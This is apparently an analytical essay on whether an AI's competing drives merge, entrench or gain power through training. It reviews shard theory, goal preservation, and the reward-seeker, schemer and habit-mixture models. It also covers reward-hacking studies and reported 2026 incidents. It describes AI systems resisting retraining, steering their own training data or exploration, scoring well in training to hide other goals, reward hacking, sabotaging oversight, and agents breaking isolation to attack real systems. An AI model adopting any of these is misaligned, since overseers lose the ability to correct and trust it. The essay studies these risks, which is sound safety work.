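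Goals with no common effect stay separate, and the planner trades them off according to their strength. If one goal nearly always loses to another, the planner may suppress it, or take it apart and look for a better combination. For example, a smoker who discovers that he smokes to relax and feel cool might switch to a stylish fidget toy. Ruthenis therefore allows that reflection may end with a short list of values.

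The outcome also depends on the order in which the agent examines its drives. Ruthenis imagines someone who enjoys looking at spiders, enjoys reading about them and has an urge to flee from them, all equally strongly. If she lives where spiders are rare, she merges the two pleasures into a liking for spiders before the fear comes up. The merged value is roughly as strong as the two pleasures combined, so when she moves to a country full of spiders, it outweighs the fear by about two to one. She may then suppress the fear, or settle for liking spiders from a distance. If she had grown up among spiders, the fear would have counted from the start, and she might have decided that they are interesting but unnerving.

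An agent may be able to undo a bad merger of its values. In people, a merged value receives the reinforcement that would have gone to the original values, which may then weaken. A neural network whose weights stay fixed while it reasons keeps its original rules, so Ruthenis thinks it could take a bad merger apart and start again. The office assistant loses this protection once the developers train its next version on the guidance.

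Some rules can act on reflection itself, for instance by rejecting any line of thought that ends in hating one's friends. Ruthenis expects such rules to have a large advantage in the final result. A reflex that responds only to the words "access denied" would lack this advantage, since it might do nothing while the assistant writes its guidance.

### Why an agent would give up its old values

The sharpest objection to value systematization came from a commenter who had once held a model nearly identical to Ruthenis's and had since abandoned it. The commenter argued that an agent that values X, Y and Z for their own sake has no reason to replace them with W, a simpler value that would generate all three. The agent might use W as a shortcut when it has to decide quickly, but it would still check its choices against X, Y and Z. Someone who loves Alice and Bob and takes up economic policy may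 work for the whole country's prosperity, but only because that helps Alice and Bob. On this view, people move from specific values to general ones partly because they forget which values were shortcuts, and an ideal agent would not forget.

Ngo replied that old values are usually too vague to preserve. People before Darwin had noticed that animals suit their surroundings, but this idea was mixed up with theology, and Darwin's theory changed what it meant. Moral rules are vague too. Many people think it is right to pull a lever that diverts a trolley from five people to one, but wrong to push someone in front of the trolley to save the five. Yet they also think it makes no moral difference whether one kills with a lever or one's hands. They have no way to reconcile these judgements until they find a broader principle. The commenter answered that such people do act in the end, so an observer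 can describe them as adding up the strengths of several values and following the total.

"Respect permissions" is vague in this way because it doesn't settle whether the assistant may use a password that its owner would gladly have lent. The assistant could settle this with a principle about the purpose of permissions, or it could add an exception for this case and change nothing else. Another commenter suggested that people often add exceptions, much as chess players' rules become more detailed and gain more exceptions with experience. Ngo's argument gives a capable agent a reason to make its values more definite, but a long list of exceptions would make them as definite as a single principle would.

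Ngo doubts that AI systems will go as far as moral philosophers in systematizing their values, just as people rarely feel any need to systematize their taste in food. He also expects early advanced AI systems to be more conservative than people about this, because human brains are smaller and learn from less data, which makes simplicity more important for people.

### Drives that protect themselves

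Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom popularized the argument that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to keep that goal. Suppose the assistant cares only about finishing tasks and expects to finish 1,000 next year. If it were retrained to care about elegant prose instead, it might finish only 600. The assistant judges the retraining by its present goal, so it has a reason to avoid being retrained, even though the retrained version would not regret the change.

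For an agent with several drives, the same reasoning gives a less definite answer. The permission drive has a reason to oppose changes that would weaken it, but not changes that would weaken the drive to please. If every drive can block changes, few changes happen and the division lasts. If only one drive understands what retraining does, only that drive can protect itself, and what happens to the others depends on it. Goal preservation therefore tends to entrench whatever balance exists when the drives first become able to influence their own development.

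In experiments, some language models have acted to protect their existing values from retraining. Omohundro and Bostrom predicted this kind of behaviour, but it could have come either from one dominant drive or from several drives that all benefited from the existing arrangement.

### The dispute over diamonds

Turner brought these possibilities together in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), a detailed story about training an AI to make lots of diamonds. Diamonds stand in for human values, which are much harder to define. The story allows for the AI killing everyone, because Turner only wants to know whether it would keep the goal its designers gave it.

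The designers begin with a robot that already has a rich model of the world, and reward it for approaching diamonds. They then set it harder and harder tasks, such as mazes and games of chess, always with a diamond at the end. Each task strengthens particular skills, but the diamond shard grows the most because a diamond is present at every reward. The robot also picks up weaker drives to win games, gain power and earn human approval.

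Eventually the robot learns how its own training works. It predicts that some updates would make it care less about diamonds and therefore make fewer of them, so it avoids those updates. It might install a tripwire that restores an earlier version of itself if its values shift, or cap the strength of rival shards. One danger Turner lists at this stage is an "internal coup", in which some shards suddenly push for a self-modification that shifts the balance in their favour.

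If the diamond shard survives, the drives merge into a single utility function, which Turner calls a values handshake. Before the merger, the drive to look at diamonds might make the robot stop to admire a nearby one and miss its chance to acquire 100 others. Acquiring the 100 first and looking afterwards would satisfy both drives better, and they merge because a single utility function removes such conflicts.

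Soares doubted most of Turner's story, including whether a robot trained around diamonds would learn to think, and whether it would care about diamonds rather than glitter. He also argued that Turner gave no reason to expect reflection to settle on diamonds. Most people couldn't bring themselves to kill 100,000 others one by one, yet some could drop a nuclear bomb that killed as many. Someone who noticed this inconsistency in himself could decide to care more about people he can't see, or less about the ones in front of him. The stronger feeling doesn't always win either. A person may greatly enjoy mocking his opponents, feel only faintly uneasy about it, and still side with the unease in the end. Soares thought Turner's account established little more than that the AI would know it had shards.

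Turner replied that the agent uses its existing drives to choose what to become. If it decides mainly on the basis of diamonds, it will reject any utility function that would produce fewer of them. He agreed that reflection is sensitive to details and that the subject needs more serious work, such as a mathematical theory of coalitions of values. But he thought that drives disappear for understandable reasons. The pleasure of mocking people clashes directly with kindness and empathy, which may be strong and active during reflection, while a drive to make diamonds and a drive to make staples compete only for energy and materials, so a compromise between them is possible, perhaps by using different comets for each.

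Turner's reply holds if the diamond shard is in charge when the robot considers its own design. But shards act only in certain contexts, and reflection may have played little part in training. Suppose the diamond shard decides 95% of the robot's ordinary choices but only 30% of the choices about the robot's design. Over 10,000 ordinary choices and 10 design choices, it decides almost 95% of the total. It may still lose control for good, because it decides only 3 of the 10 design choices, which matter most.

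One commenter on the exchange proposed training the AI to reflect and rewarding it for concluding in favour of diamonds. Another expected the drives closest to planning, such as curiosity or a drive for power, to dominate reflection. The AI would then plan around its other drives, as a person might plan around a weakness for ice cream. Turner and Soares both argued from examples and plausibility, so the central question still needs experiments on which drives are active when a trained system reasons about itself.

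### Choosing a bad merger

Drives that reach an agreement may still choose badly. In a separate discussion, Turner considered an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds. Its dog shard makes it daydream at work, so it ends up with less of both. The shards therefore have a reason to adopt a decision procedure that prevents the daydreaming. Turner expects them to reject any utility function they can foresee leading to absurd results, such as a universe tiled half with dog-like shapes and half with diamond-like ones.

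His critic in that discussion agreed but pointed out that the shards may not be very clever and could make a mistake. Competition with other AI systems might also push them to merge before they are ready. And a utility function that satisfies the AI's drives may be terrible for people.

Suppose the assistant's drives are considering two merged goals, one that the staff get what they need and the other that the staff make as few complaints as possible. In every case in the logs, the two goals favour the same action. They favour different actions only when the assistant gains control of the complaints form, since deleting the form would reduce complaints to zero. The drives would reject the second goal if they thought of this, but nothing in the logs would prompt them to. If they adopted it and left the merger open to revision, they could correct the error later, but a utility function that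 protects itself from further change would make the error permanent.

Ruthenis expects a planner to make this worse by exploiting gaps in the drives it combines. If a drive to protect people were indifferent to some type of injury, the planner could satisfy a weaker, hostile drive by allowing that injury. The protective drive would not prevent this, however strong it was.

### Keeping a deal with a later self

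If the drives don't merge, they depend on later versions of the agent to keep their deals. In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo grants that nothing outside the agent enforces these deals, and that later versions could be under huge pressure to break them. The pressure is greatest when an earlier version was badly mistaken and keeping its promise now means giving up a lot. Some decision theorists argue that an agent should keep a promise if the other party made the deal only because it could foresee that the agent would keep it. Ngo thinks this argument doesn't work here, because the earlier version is usually too limited to make that prediction.

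His tentative answer is self-trust. An agent that breaks its past self's promises has no reason to expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now, and every version does better if they all keep their promises. Suppose each version of the assistant makes a promise that the next version inherits. A version loses 2 units of value by keeping the promise it inherits, and gains 5 if the next version keeps the one it makes. If every version keeps its inherited promise, each gains 3 overall. A version that breaks its inherited promise avoids the loss of 2, so it does better by keeping the promise only if this raises the chance that the next version will do the same by more than 2/5, or 40 percentage points.

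One version's conduct probably doesn't affect the next that strongly. The next version might read the logs and follow the example, much as Ainslie's man goes to bed on time because he treats tonight as a precedent. But he can also stay up on his birthday by deciding that it doesn't count, and a cleverer assistant has an even better excuse. It can say that its predecessor made the promise in ignorance, so breaking it sets no precedent for promises made with more knowledge.

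A version that expects to be the last also poses a problem, because it has no successor to worry about and gains nothing by keeping its promise. If the version before it foresees this, it has nothing to gain either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier version, back to the first. Uncertainty about which version will be the last helps. If each version thinks there is a 90% chance of a successor, a promise it makes is worth at most 4.5 to it on average, and the required effect rises only to about 44 points.

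The sacrifice a promise requires can also change as the agent grows. Ngo's childhood goals became easier to satisfy as his resources increased, and a promise to copy one folder a month would likewise become easier for the assistant to keep. But a promise never to borrow passwords would require a larger sacrifice as the assistant became more capable, because it could achieve more with a borrowed password. If that sacrifice reached 6, no amount of self-trust would make the promise worth keeping in this example, since a version can get at most 5 in return. So self-trust protects modest claims better than it protects restrictions, which are often what people would most like an AI to keep.

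An agent that can rewrite itself can also change its successors so that they don't want to break the deal. Ngo cites Garrabrant's claim that agents which gain computing power and can rewrite themselves become updateless, meaning that they follow the policy an earlier self would have chosen instead of whatever looks best now. Ngo reads this as support for respecting one's past selves. But in that case the deal holds mainly because the earlier self did the rewriting, and the later self's loyalty contributes little. The drives would then have to trust whichever of them did the rewriting.

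### Steering its own training

Most AI systems can't edit their own weights, so their drives would have to use the indirect methods Ngo describes: shaping the training data, persuading whoever controls the training, and steering how the agent explores and thinks. He expects shaping the data to matter more as AI systems become better than people at labelling it.

Exploration hacking, or controlling what the agent tries, works because reinforcement can only strengthen actions that the agent takes. Suppose training would reward any job that the assistant finished with a borrowed password, and the permission drive tries to keep that habit from forming. If the assistant had a 1 in 1,000 chance of borrowing a password on each practice run, it would almost certainly do so at least once in 10,000 runs. For a 90% chance of never doing it, the drive would have to lower the chance per run to about 1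 in 100,000. A planning drive would need tight control over the agent to do this, although a strong enough reflex could do it without any plan.

Controlling how the agent thinks, or gradient hacking, is harder still. In *Value systematization*, Ngo imagines a model that works out which new values would best unify its current ones, so that training will write them into its weights. The model would have to understand quite precisely how training assigns credit to its thoughts. Writing training data takes only ordinary planning and access to the data. The quarterly guidance gives the assistant both, so shaping the guidance is much easier for a drive than either kind of hacking.

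People can also alter the balance just by being there. Ngo suggests that a drive that sides with humans might gain influence because it could easily warn them about the other drives, even if it never did. This would give the permission drive something close to an outside enforcer, as long as the other drives couldn't block the warning and the developers would act on it.

### What people do when they see their own inconsistencies

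Economists have tested a simple form of reflection in people. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked participants whether they wanted their choices to follow six rules from decision theory, including transitivity and independence. If someone adopted transitivity and chose lottery A over B and B over C, the experimenters could choose A over C for them and pay out accordingly. Participants accepted the rules about 85% of the time, but accepted deliberately perverse versions, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer C to A", only about 10% of the time.

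The participants then made a series of choices between lotteries, and those who had adopted a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. Finally, the experimenters showed them each rule alongside the choices that broke it, and let them change either, both or neither. In 47% of these conflicts they changed their choices to fit the rule, and in 13% they gave up the rule. In just over a third they changed neither, and still said they wanted to follow the rule.

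The result depends on the rule. Across all six rules, participants revised their choices more often to fit the standard rules than to fit the perverse ones. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one rule at a time and found that this difference came from only two rules. One was transitivity, and the other requires someone who picks an option out of three to pick it again when one of the others is removed. They confirmed the result for the second rule in a new experiment with 451 people, though the effects were smaller. They found no robust effect for the other four rules, including independence.

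Garrabrant rejects the independence axiom, which an agent must satisfy to have a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function. These experiments therefore offer some support for the idea that reflection removes circular preferences, but little for the idea that it produces a single utility function. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognise violations of the more complicated rules even when prompted, in which case a more capable agent might revise more. However, in a shorter online experiment on independence, Nielsen and Rehbeck found that people who scored lower on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to revise their choices to satisfy the axiom, though they treat this finding as only suggestive.

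The stakes were also small, since no prize exceeded $30 and nobody had to give up anything they cared about. A person who readily corrects a choice between two lotteries may be much slower to give up a loyalty that conflicts with an ambition. The experiments also couldn't detect indifference, or the preference for leaving a decision to chance that led Garrabrant to question independence.

### When a fallible agent edits itself

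Changing one's drives is riskier than changing a choice, because the changed agent decides what to change next. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016 that giving a perfectly rational agent the option to modify itself is harmless. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020), Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak showed that this does not hold for agents with limited rationality. They examined agents that sometimes choose the wrong action, have slightly wrong values, have an inaccurate model of the world or discount the future at the wrong rate. When such agents can modify themselves, their performance may deteriorate exponentially, and those that start out aligned with human values may gradually drift away from them.

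Small errors can lead to exponential decline. If each modification reduced an agent's performance by 2%, it would have about 36% left after 50 modifications and 13% after 100. Compounding errors also weaken the argument for goal preservation, which depends on the agent being able to tell which changes would damage its goal. If Turner's robot approves an update that makes it care slightly more about shiny objects in general, the new version will judge the next update by its slightly different standard, so it will have no reason to correct the mistake.

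The discounting errors that Tětek and colleagues examined could matter especially for a divided agent, because bargains tend to shift influence towards the more patient drive. An update that raised one drive's daily discount factor from 0.95 to 0.99 would look harmless at first, but it could eventually leave a rival at 0.95 with almost no influence.

A cautious agent could make few changes, test them on copies and keep an earlier version for comparison, as Turner's robot does with its tripwires. But the agent writes the tripwires itself, so they may share its blind spots. Turner's robot can also experiment on itself as slowly as it likes, because it has already removed its competitors. An AI system that still had rivals would be under pressure to change itself sooner and with less testing.

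## Whether training favours power-seeking drives

Training shapes an agent's drives long before the agent can reflect on them. If training tends to strengthen a power-seeking drive, that drive will be much stronger than the others by the time reflection begins. If it strengthens whatever habits earn reward, the agent will begin reflecting with many small drives. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, covers both possibilities.

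### How a drive gains influence in training

In this model, a drive gains influence when it causes behaviour that the training process selects. Suppose developers train the office assistant on practice jobs, and an automatic grader gives it a point if the files are in the right folder by noon. In some jobs the assistant meets an access error and finds a password. The drive to finish tasks makes it more likely to use the password, and when it does, the files arrive on time and it gets the point. The training update then strengthens whatever led to that action, including the drive to finish tasks. The permission drive favoured waiting for an answer, which earned no point, so its share of influence falls.

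Because selection acts on behaviour, it can't distinguish between drives that cause the same behaviour. Mallen and Shlegeris lay out a chain of causes. The assistant's actions affect the files, the files affect the score, the score affects which drives the update strengthens, and those drives affect what the assistant does once people are using it. A drive that aims at the score, or at anything further along the chain, has a reason to favour high-scoring actions. Habits can also produce those actions without aiming at either. So three kinds of motivation can do as well as possible in training:

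- A reward-seeker aims at the score itself, or at something very close to it.
- A schemer aims at something beyond training, such as long-term power, and scores well in order to keep its influence until then.
- A mixture of narrow motivations has no drive that aims at the score, but its habits together produce high-scoring behaviour in every training situation.

All three use the password in the practice jobs. The drive the developers wanted, to finish tasks within the assistant's permissions, does worse. If the grader rewards a breach in 5 of every 100 jobs, that drive earns at most 95 points while the others can earn 100. A flawed grader therefore selects against the intended drive, but not necessarily for a drive towards power.

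The differences appear when circumstances change. Suppose the assistant learns that nobody will score its work during a holiday week. A reward-seeker would have no reason to do the work well, and a schemer might use the week to gain access to more accounts. A mixture of habits would probably carry on much as before, still using any password it came across.

### Which motivation training is likely to produce

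The main argument that training favours reward-seekers is that their aim is simple. One aim covers every training task, including tasks the developers add later, and the AI doesn't need to plan beyond its score. Some related aims share these advantages. An AI might want the update to reinforce each of its actions, or want to be deployed whatever it scores. The second aim is closer to scheming, because such an AI would accept a lower score if that made deployment more likely.

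The argument is weaker than it first appears, because wanting a high score is a small part of what the assistant needs. It also has to know how to find the folder, read the error message and copy the files. An assistant with a mixture of habits needs the same skills, so a reward-seeker is simpler only if its aim replaces many separate habits.

The argument for expecting schemers, AIs that score well in training to serve a long-term goal, is that almost any such goal, such as preserving a company's archive, gives an AI a reason to score well now. If training picked more or less at random among drives that score equally well, it would usually pick a schemer. But training doesn't pick at random. A schemer has to know that it is in training and work out on every job that a good score serves its goal, which takes computation and leaves room for error. If that reasoning fails in 1 job out of 100,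 a simple habit of finishing the job scores higher.

A language model begins reinforcement learning with many habits learned from human writing, which favours a mixture. Updates strengthen whichever habits are already active, and nothing forces them to merge while they score well together. A wider range of tasks strains the mixture more, because each new kind of task may need a new habit.

Mallen and Shlegeris present their model as a simplification. Which of the three emerges depends on the computations neural networks learn most readily, and they don't claim to know this. The model also works less well for an AI that has a mistaken idea of what its training rewards, since its drives may then aim at the wrong thing. It doesn't yet cover developers who judge an AI's reasoning as well as its actions, or ideas that spread between copies of an AI after training.

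### Does selection for reward create a drive for reward?

In a 2022 summary of shard theory, the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan (writing as LawrenceC) argued that training selects for AIs that get more reward, and that fewer shortcuts match the reward as tasks become more varied. For instance, an agent that always finds a coin at the right-hand end of a level can learn to run right, but this habit fails if some levels put the coin on the left. With enough variety, Chan expects training to favour agents that represent the reward and aim at it directly.

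Turner had argued the opposite in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He claims that deep reinforcement learning, the kind that trains neural networks, will not produce agents that primarily value their reward signal. He also claims that designers shouldn't think of reward as a statement of how good an outcome is, because reward only strengthens the computations that led to it.

In the discussion below Chan's summary, Turner based his objection on the fact that an update can only strengthen behaviour that has occurred, which also makes exploration hacking possible. He wrote that "SGD [stochastic gradient descent] isn't updating the agent on things which didn't happen". He imagined a glitch that would give AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program, a million points for a precise sequence of 300 actions. Even with a 90% chance of getting each action right, the program would complete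 the sequence only about twice in 100 trillion attempts. Training would not in practice select for using the glitch, although doing so would maximise reward.

The same point applies to exploits that are merely rare. Suppose the assistant can take a shortcut that earns a point, while any other action earns nothing. Under the simplest training rule, the assistant's behaviour changes only after runs in which it takes the shortcut. If p is its current probability of doing so, the log-odds rise on average by a fixed step times p(1 − p) per run. With a step of 0.01, p takes about 1,300 runs to rise from 10% to 50%. Reaching 50% takes about 5,700 runs from 2% and more than 100,000 from 0.1%. So training favours drives that are already active when it begins, and a planning drive can add to this advantage by steering the assistant away from situations that would reward its rivals.

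Chan accepted that early experience can have lasting effects. A simple learner may keep repeating the first path that brought it any reward. But he expected developers to solve many of these exploration problems by first training models on large amounts of data or by having them imitate people.

Another commenter pointed out that the developers are also selecting, since they will notice reward hacking and change the training to prevent it. A participant on the other side replied that this only replaces one target with another, because developers who stop training when a second measure looks good are selecting for a combination of the two. Turner thought this kind of selection was far too weak. Choosing the best of 12 training runs provides at most log₂ 12 bits of selection (about 3.6), whereas gradient updates repeatedly adjust the network's weights directly.

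The participants also disagreed about how behaviour carries over to new situations. Turner compared developers to someone hiring a dogsitter, who can reject a candidate for stealing during the interview but learns only a little from this about what the others will do in an empty house. One participant replied that agents trained on an Atari game usually play well from a new starting position, so the tendency to get reward carries over. Turner agreed, but said many different drives would produce this result.

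Paul Christiano made a narrower claim, quoted in the same discussion, that an agent should maximise reward conditional on the episode appearing in training. This avoids part of Turner's objection because it doesn't cover situations that training never includes, which are the ones where a reward-seeker, a schemer and a set of habits would behave differently.

The two sides disagreed less than their slogans suggest. Turner thought there was a 2–5% chance that agents would end up making decisions mainly based on something very close to reward, and about a 60% chance that they would value reward at least somewhat for its own sake. Chan thought reward hacking was quite likely by default but far from inevitable. Both views allow for an agent that has a drive for reward alongside other drives.

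The answer may also depend on the algorithm. The post *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments showing which ones. Some algorithms predict the reward from each possible plan and choose the plan with the highest prediction, so they aim at predicted reward by design. A network that maps situations directly to actions has no such step, so its designers have to find out what it learned.

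### Two goals in a maze

Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied a network of the second kind in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). The network controlled an artificial mouse that another team had trained to find cheese. In training, it earned 10 points for reaching the cheese, which was always in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right of the maze. Heading for the cheese and heading for the corner therefore earned the same reward, just as different motivations can be consistent with the same training record.

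The researchers then put the cheese anywhere in the maze. They kept about 5,200 mazes that had a square where the mouse had to choose between the path to the cheese and the path to the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in about 71% of them, and in many of the others it went towards the corner. Three distances, including the one from the decision square to the cheese, predicted with 82% accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps, which suggests that seeing cheese nearby set off the drive to reach it.

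They also looked for the cheese drive inside the network. One middle layer has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers, and 11 of these channels showed where the cheese was. In 200 mazes, the researchers replaced the values in those channels with values from another maze. This changed the most likely move at the decision square 40% of the time when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and 11% of the time when it was in the same place.

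Next, they set a single number in channel 55 to +5.5. The mouse often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The effect was partial, and it weakened as the target moved away from the route to the corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the real cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also have tracked the cheese's location.

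In another test, the researchers recorded the layer's activity with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted the difference, the "cheese vector", while the mouse was moving. This made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese. Adding a similar vector for the corner made it more likely to go there. Both effects appeared when the researchers made the two changes together, so they could adjust one drive with little effect on the other. These tests come close to measuring influence directly, but they had limits, since adding the cheese vector and subtracting the corner vector had no such effects.

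Critics questioned how far the result would extend. One offered an even bet that DreamerV3, a more advanced algorithm that learns a model of its surroundings, would find the cheese in more than 90% of new mazes. Turner said this would somewhat surprise him. He didn't think the network in the experiment was too weak, because another with a quarter of the channels in each layer also got the cheese almost every time in training. Networks trained with cheese in a much larger area still sometimes went to the corner. But he thought this type of network was badly suited to searching through plans. The experiment shows that one reward can create two separate drives, but it gives little evidence about which would win if either could plan.

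### When reward hacking spreads

Large language models train on many kinds of task, so they offer a better test of whether one drive becomes general. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the reward for one kind of task and tested it on others. After it learned to cheat on coding tasks, its rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) rose from 36.2% to 58.7%. After it learned sycophancy, its rate of cheating on code rose from 4.2% to 28.3%. Training on three kinds of task at once produced more reward hacking than training on any one kind.

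The researchers had trained this model to find exploits, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary training has the same effect. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that hacking also spread from a simple number puzzle to standard programming tests. Hacking was less common on harder problems, perhaps because they were also harder to cheat on.

It is less clear whether reward hacking makes models behave worse in other ways. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers reported that a version of o3-mini, after learning to reward hack, sabotaged oversight more often than a comparison model. A version of GPT-4o trained on examples of hacking gave no misaligned answers on their main test, and neither did its comparison model. But an internal feature linked to a toxic persona was more active in the version trained on hacking.

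Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, used open models to repeat an Anthropic experiment in which reward hacking had led to wider misalignment. When the prompt described the hacks and asked the models not to use them, all four models still learned to hack under most settings. The wider misalignment varied a great deal. One version of Olmo behaved badly in 12.8% of cases on average across six tests, mostly because it framed a colleague 65% of the time in one of them. Its rate on a set of general questions was 2.5%. In another set-up, the largest model they trained became less misaligned after it learned to hack.

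A strong general drive towards bad behaviour would probably have produced more even results. These look more like the product of several tendencies that training strengthened by different amounts.

One possible explanation for the wider misbehaviour is that models learn to see themselves as cheats. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested a remedy based on this idea. A model was trained on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, then rewarded on coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong. The documents did not prevent wider misalignment. Either the new belief was too superficial to matter, or the misbehaviour has another cause.

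### Measuring a drive towards the grader

None of these studies can distinguish a general drive for reward from a collection of hacking habits. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to separate the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). They trained two copies of a model on different sets of fictional documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other learned the reverse.

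The researchers then compared how often each copy used list comprehensions. If the first used them in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the "grader gap" would be 50 percentage points. A model that followed the users instead would have a negative gap. Including the users as a second authority matters because a model that learned only about the grader might assume that users shared its preference. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends causally on its beliefs about what the grader prefers.

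They applied the test to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. The grader gap grew from the early to the late stages, while the gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. The late version's honesty also depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded, for example when it could finish a task only by breaking a promise. To check the method, they tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version. A second hacking model, which Redwood thought had absorbed the habit less deeply, changed much less.

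This is the best evidence so far that training can strengthen one drive across many situations, as Chan expected. But it comes from a single run, and the gap shows only that the grader's preferences affect the model's choices. Højmark and colleagues stress that their definition covers both a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake (a reward-seeker) and one that uses it to protect some other goal (a schemer). The test therefore can't tell them apart. They also note that a model may hack through a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without considering the grader.

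### Agents that broke their limits

In 2026, several AI systems broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The largest incident happened in July, when OpenAI was testing agents on tasks that involved exploiting software flaws. METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although agents recognised in their reasoning that this was outside their assigned tasks. At least one refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

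Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to pass anyway. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the program that scored them worked. This suggests that a drive to get a good result overrode the agents' limits in hundreds of cases. But some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which a drive for one's own score would not explain. A drive for the group's success would fit better, as would a habit of cooperating with anyone working on the same problem. Because the records were so long, the investigators also relied heavily on AI tools that were often unreliable.

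Anthropic examined four incidents in which its own models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during exercises that required them to retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models were told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. The investigators found two recurring problems: reckless pursuit of the task, and biased reasoning in which the models misread or dismissed evidence that the systems were real.

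The models differed in what stopped them. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it. When the investigators replayed the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model became more likely to mention possible harm but mostly continued. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company it knew was real, assuming the company was part of the exercise. When the investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. A third model stopped once it realised its target was real, but carried on in most reruns.

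These results look more like a contest between drives than a completed takeover. The drive to finish the task often won, but strong enough evidence of harm or of missing permission changed the outcome. Later training appears to have shifted the balance. In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

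Anthropic could not find a single root cause in its training. Examples of biased reasoning appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more common, so the company thinks its training tasks probably don't reward this behaviour directly. It also found that more alignment training reduced the behaviour. This is evidence against an already entrenched drive, although Anthropic was assessing its own models and METR had only just agreed to investigate independently.

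The incidents come from a narrow range of security exercises, run without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its released models. Several involved tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. The incidents can't show how much the same drive affects a model drafting letters or copying invoices. Anthropic's search of about 481 million records found no other case as serious, but most of those records probably gave the model no comparable opportunity.

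The incidents provide even less evidence about power-seeking. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task, and the access its models gained was useful for completing that task. Testing for a drive for long-term power would require seeing what a model does with access that no longer helps its score.

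## Whether more capable systems behave more coherently

A compromise between drives and a takeover by one drive would both leave an agent acting on a single ranking of outcomes. If capable agents end up in either state, their choices should become more coherent as their abilities grow. In 2023, the machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed instead that smarter agents tend to be less coherent, with inconsistent goals and self-undermining behaviour. He called this the "hot mess theory of intelligence".

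### A survey of 60 minds

Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea with the help of 14 volunteers who had, or were working towards, a PhD and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four people listed 60 entities, made up of machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and human institutions. Five people then ranked the entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The coherence group judged how well a single fixed utility function could explain an entity's behaviour, how consistent its goals were, and how far it was from being a "hot mess of self-undermining behavior". Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell the volunteers his hypothesis.

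In a survey that Sohl-Dickstein called a pilot, one group of volunteers ranked living creatures, institutions and machine learning models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. In all three categories, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The volunteers largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, which suggests that they understood coherence in different ways.

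He also raised the difficulty that people may see incoherence in any behaviour they don't understand, so a crow may seem less coherent than a sea anemone just because more of its actions puzzle them. Commenters pointed out that simple things have few ways to behave inconsistently. An oak tree in a box with a lever that releases water will never pull the lever, however dry it gets, yet it seems more coherent than a rat because a simple description fits it better.

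The commenter who gave the oak tree example also suspected that the pattern among institutions came from how they were selected. An organisation can become well known by being clever or well run, and one that is neither is rarely listed. Among the famous ones, the cleverest would then tend to be less well run, even if the two qualities were unrelated in organisations generally.

Even if more capable agents are less coherent, they could still be better at getting what they want. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability times the fraction it applies coherently. An agent with a capability of 10 that applies 80% of it coherently would have an effective capability of 8, while one with a capability of 100 that applies 30% would have 30. One critic replied that developers train AI systems for effective capability, because a system that keeps undermining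 itself fails at its tasks.

The most relevant reply for divided agents was that the survey question combined two ideas of coherence, which a single ranking can't separate. An entity can seem coherent because its goal is simple or because its parts work well together. A person with complicated values whose motives cooperate is coherent only in the second sense. Someone who keeps making the same resolution and breaking it lacks the second kind of coherence, which is the kind that matters for conflict between drives.

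### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions about coherence with measurements of language models' mistakes. The team, which included Sohl-Dickstein, gave a model the same task many times and asked how much its mistakes varied. The calculation uses a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

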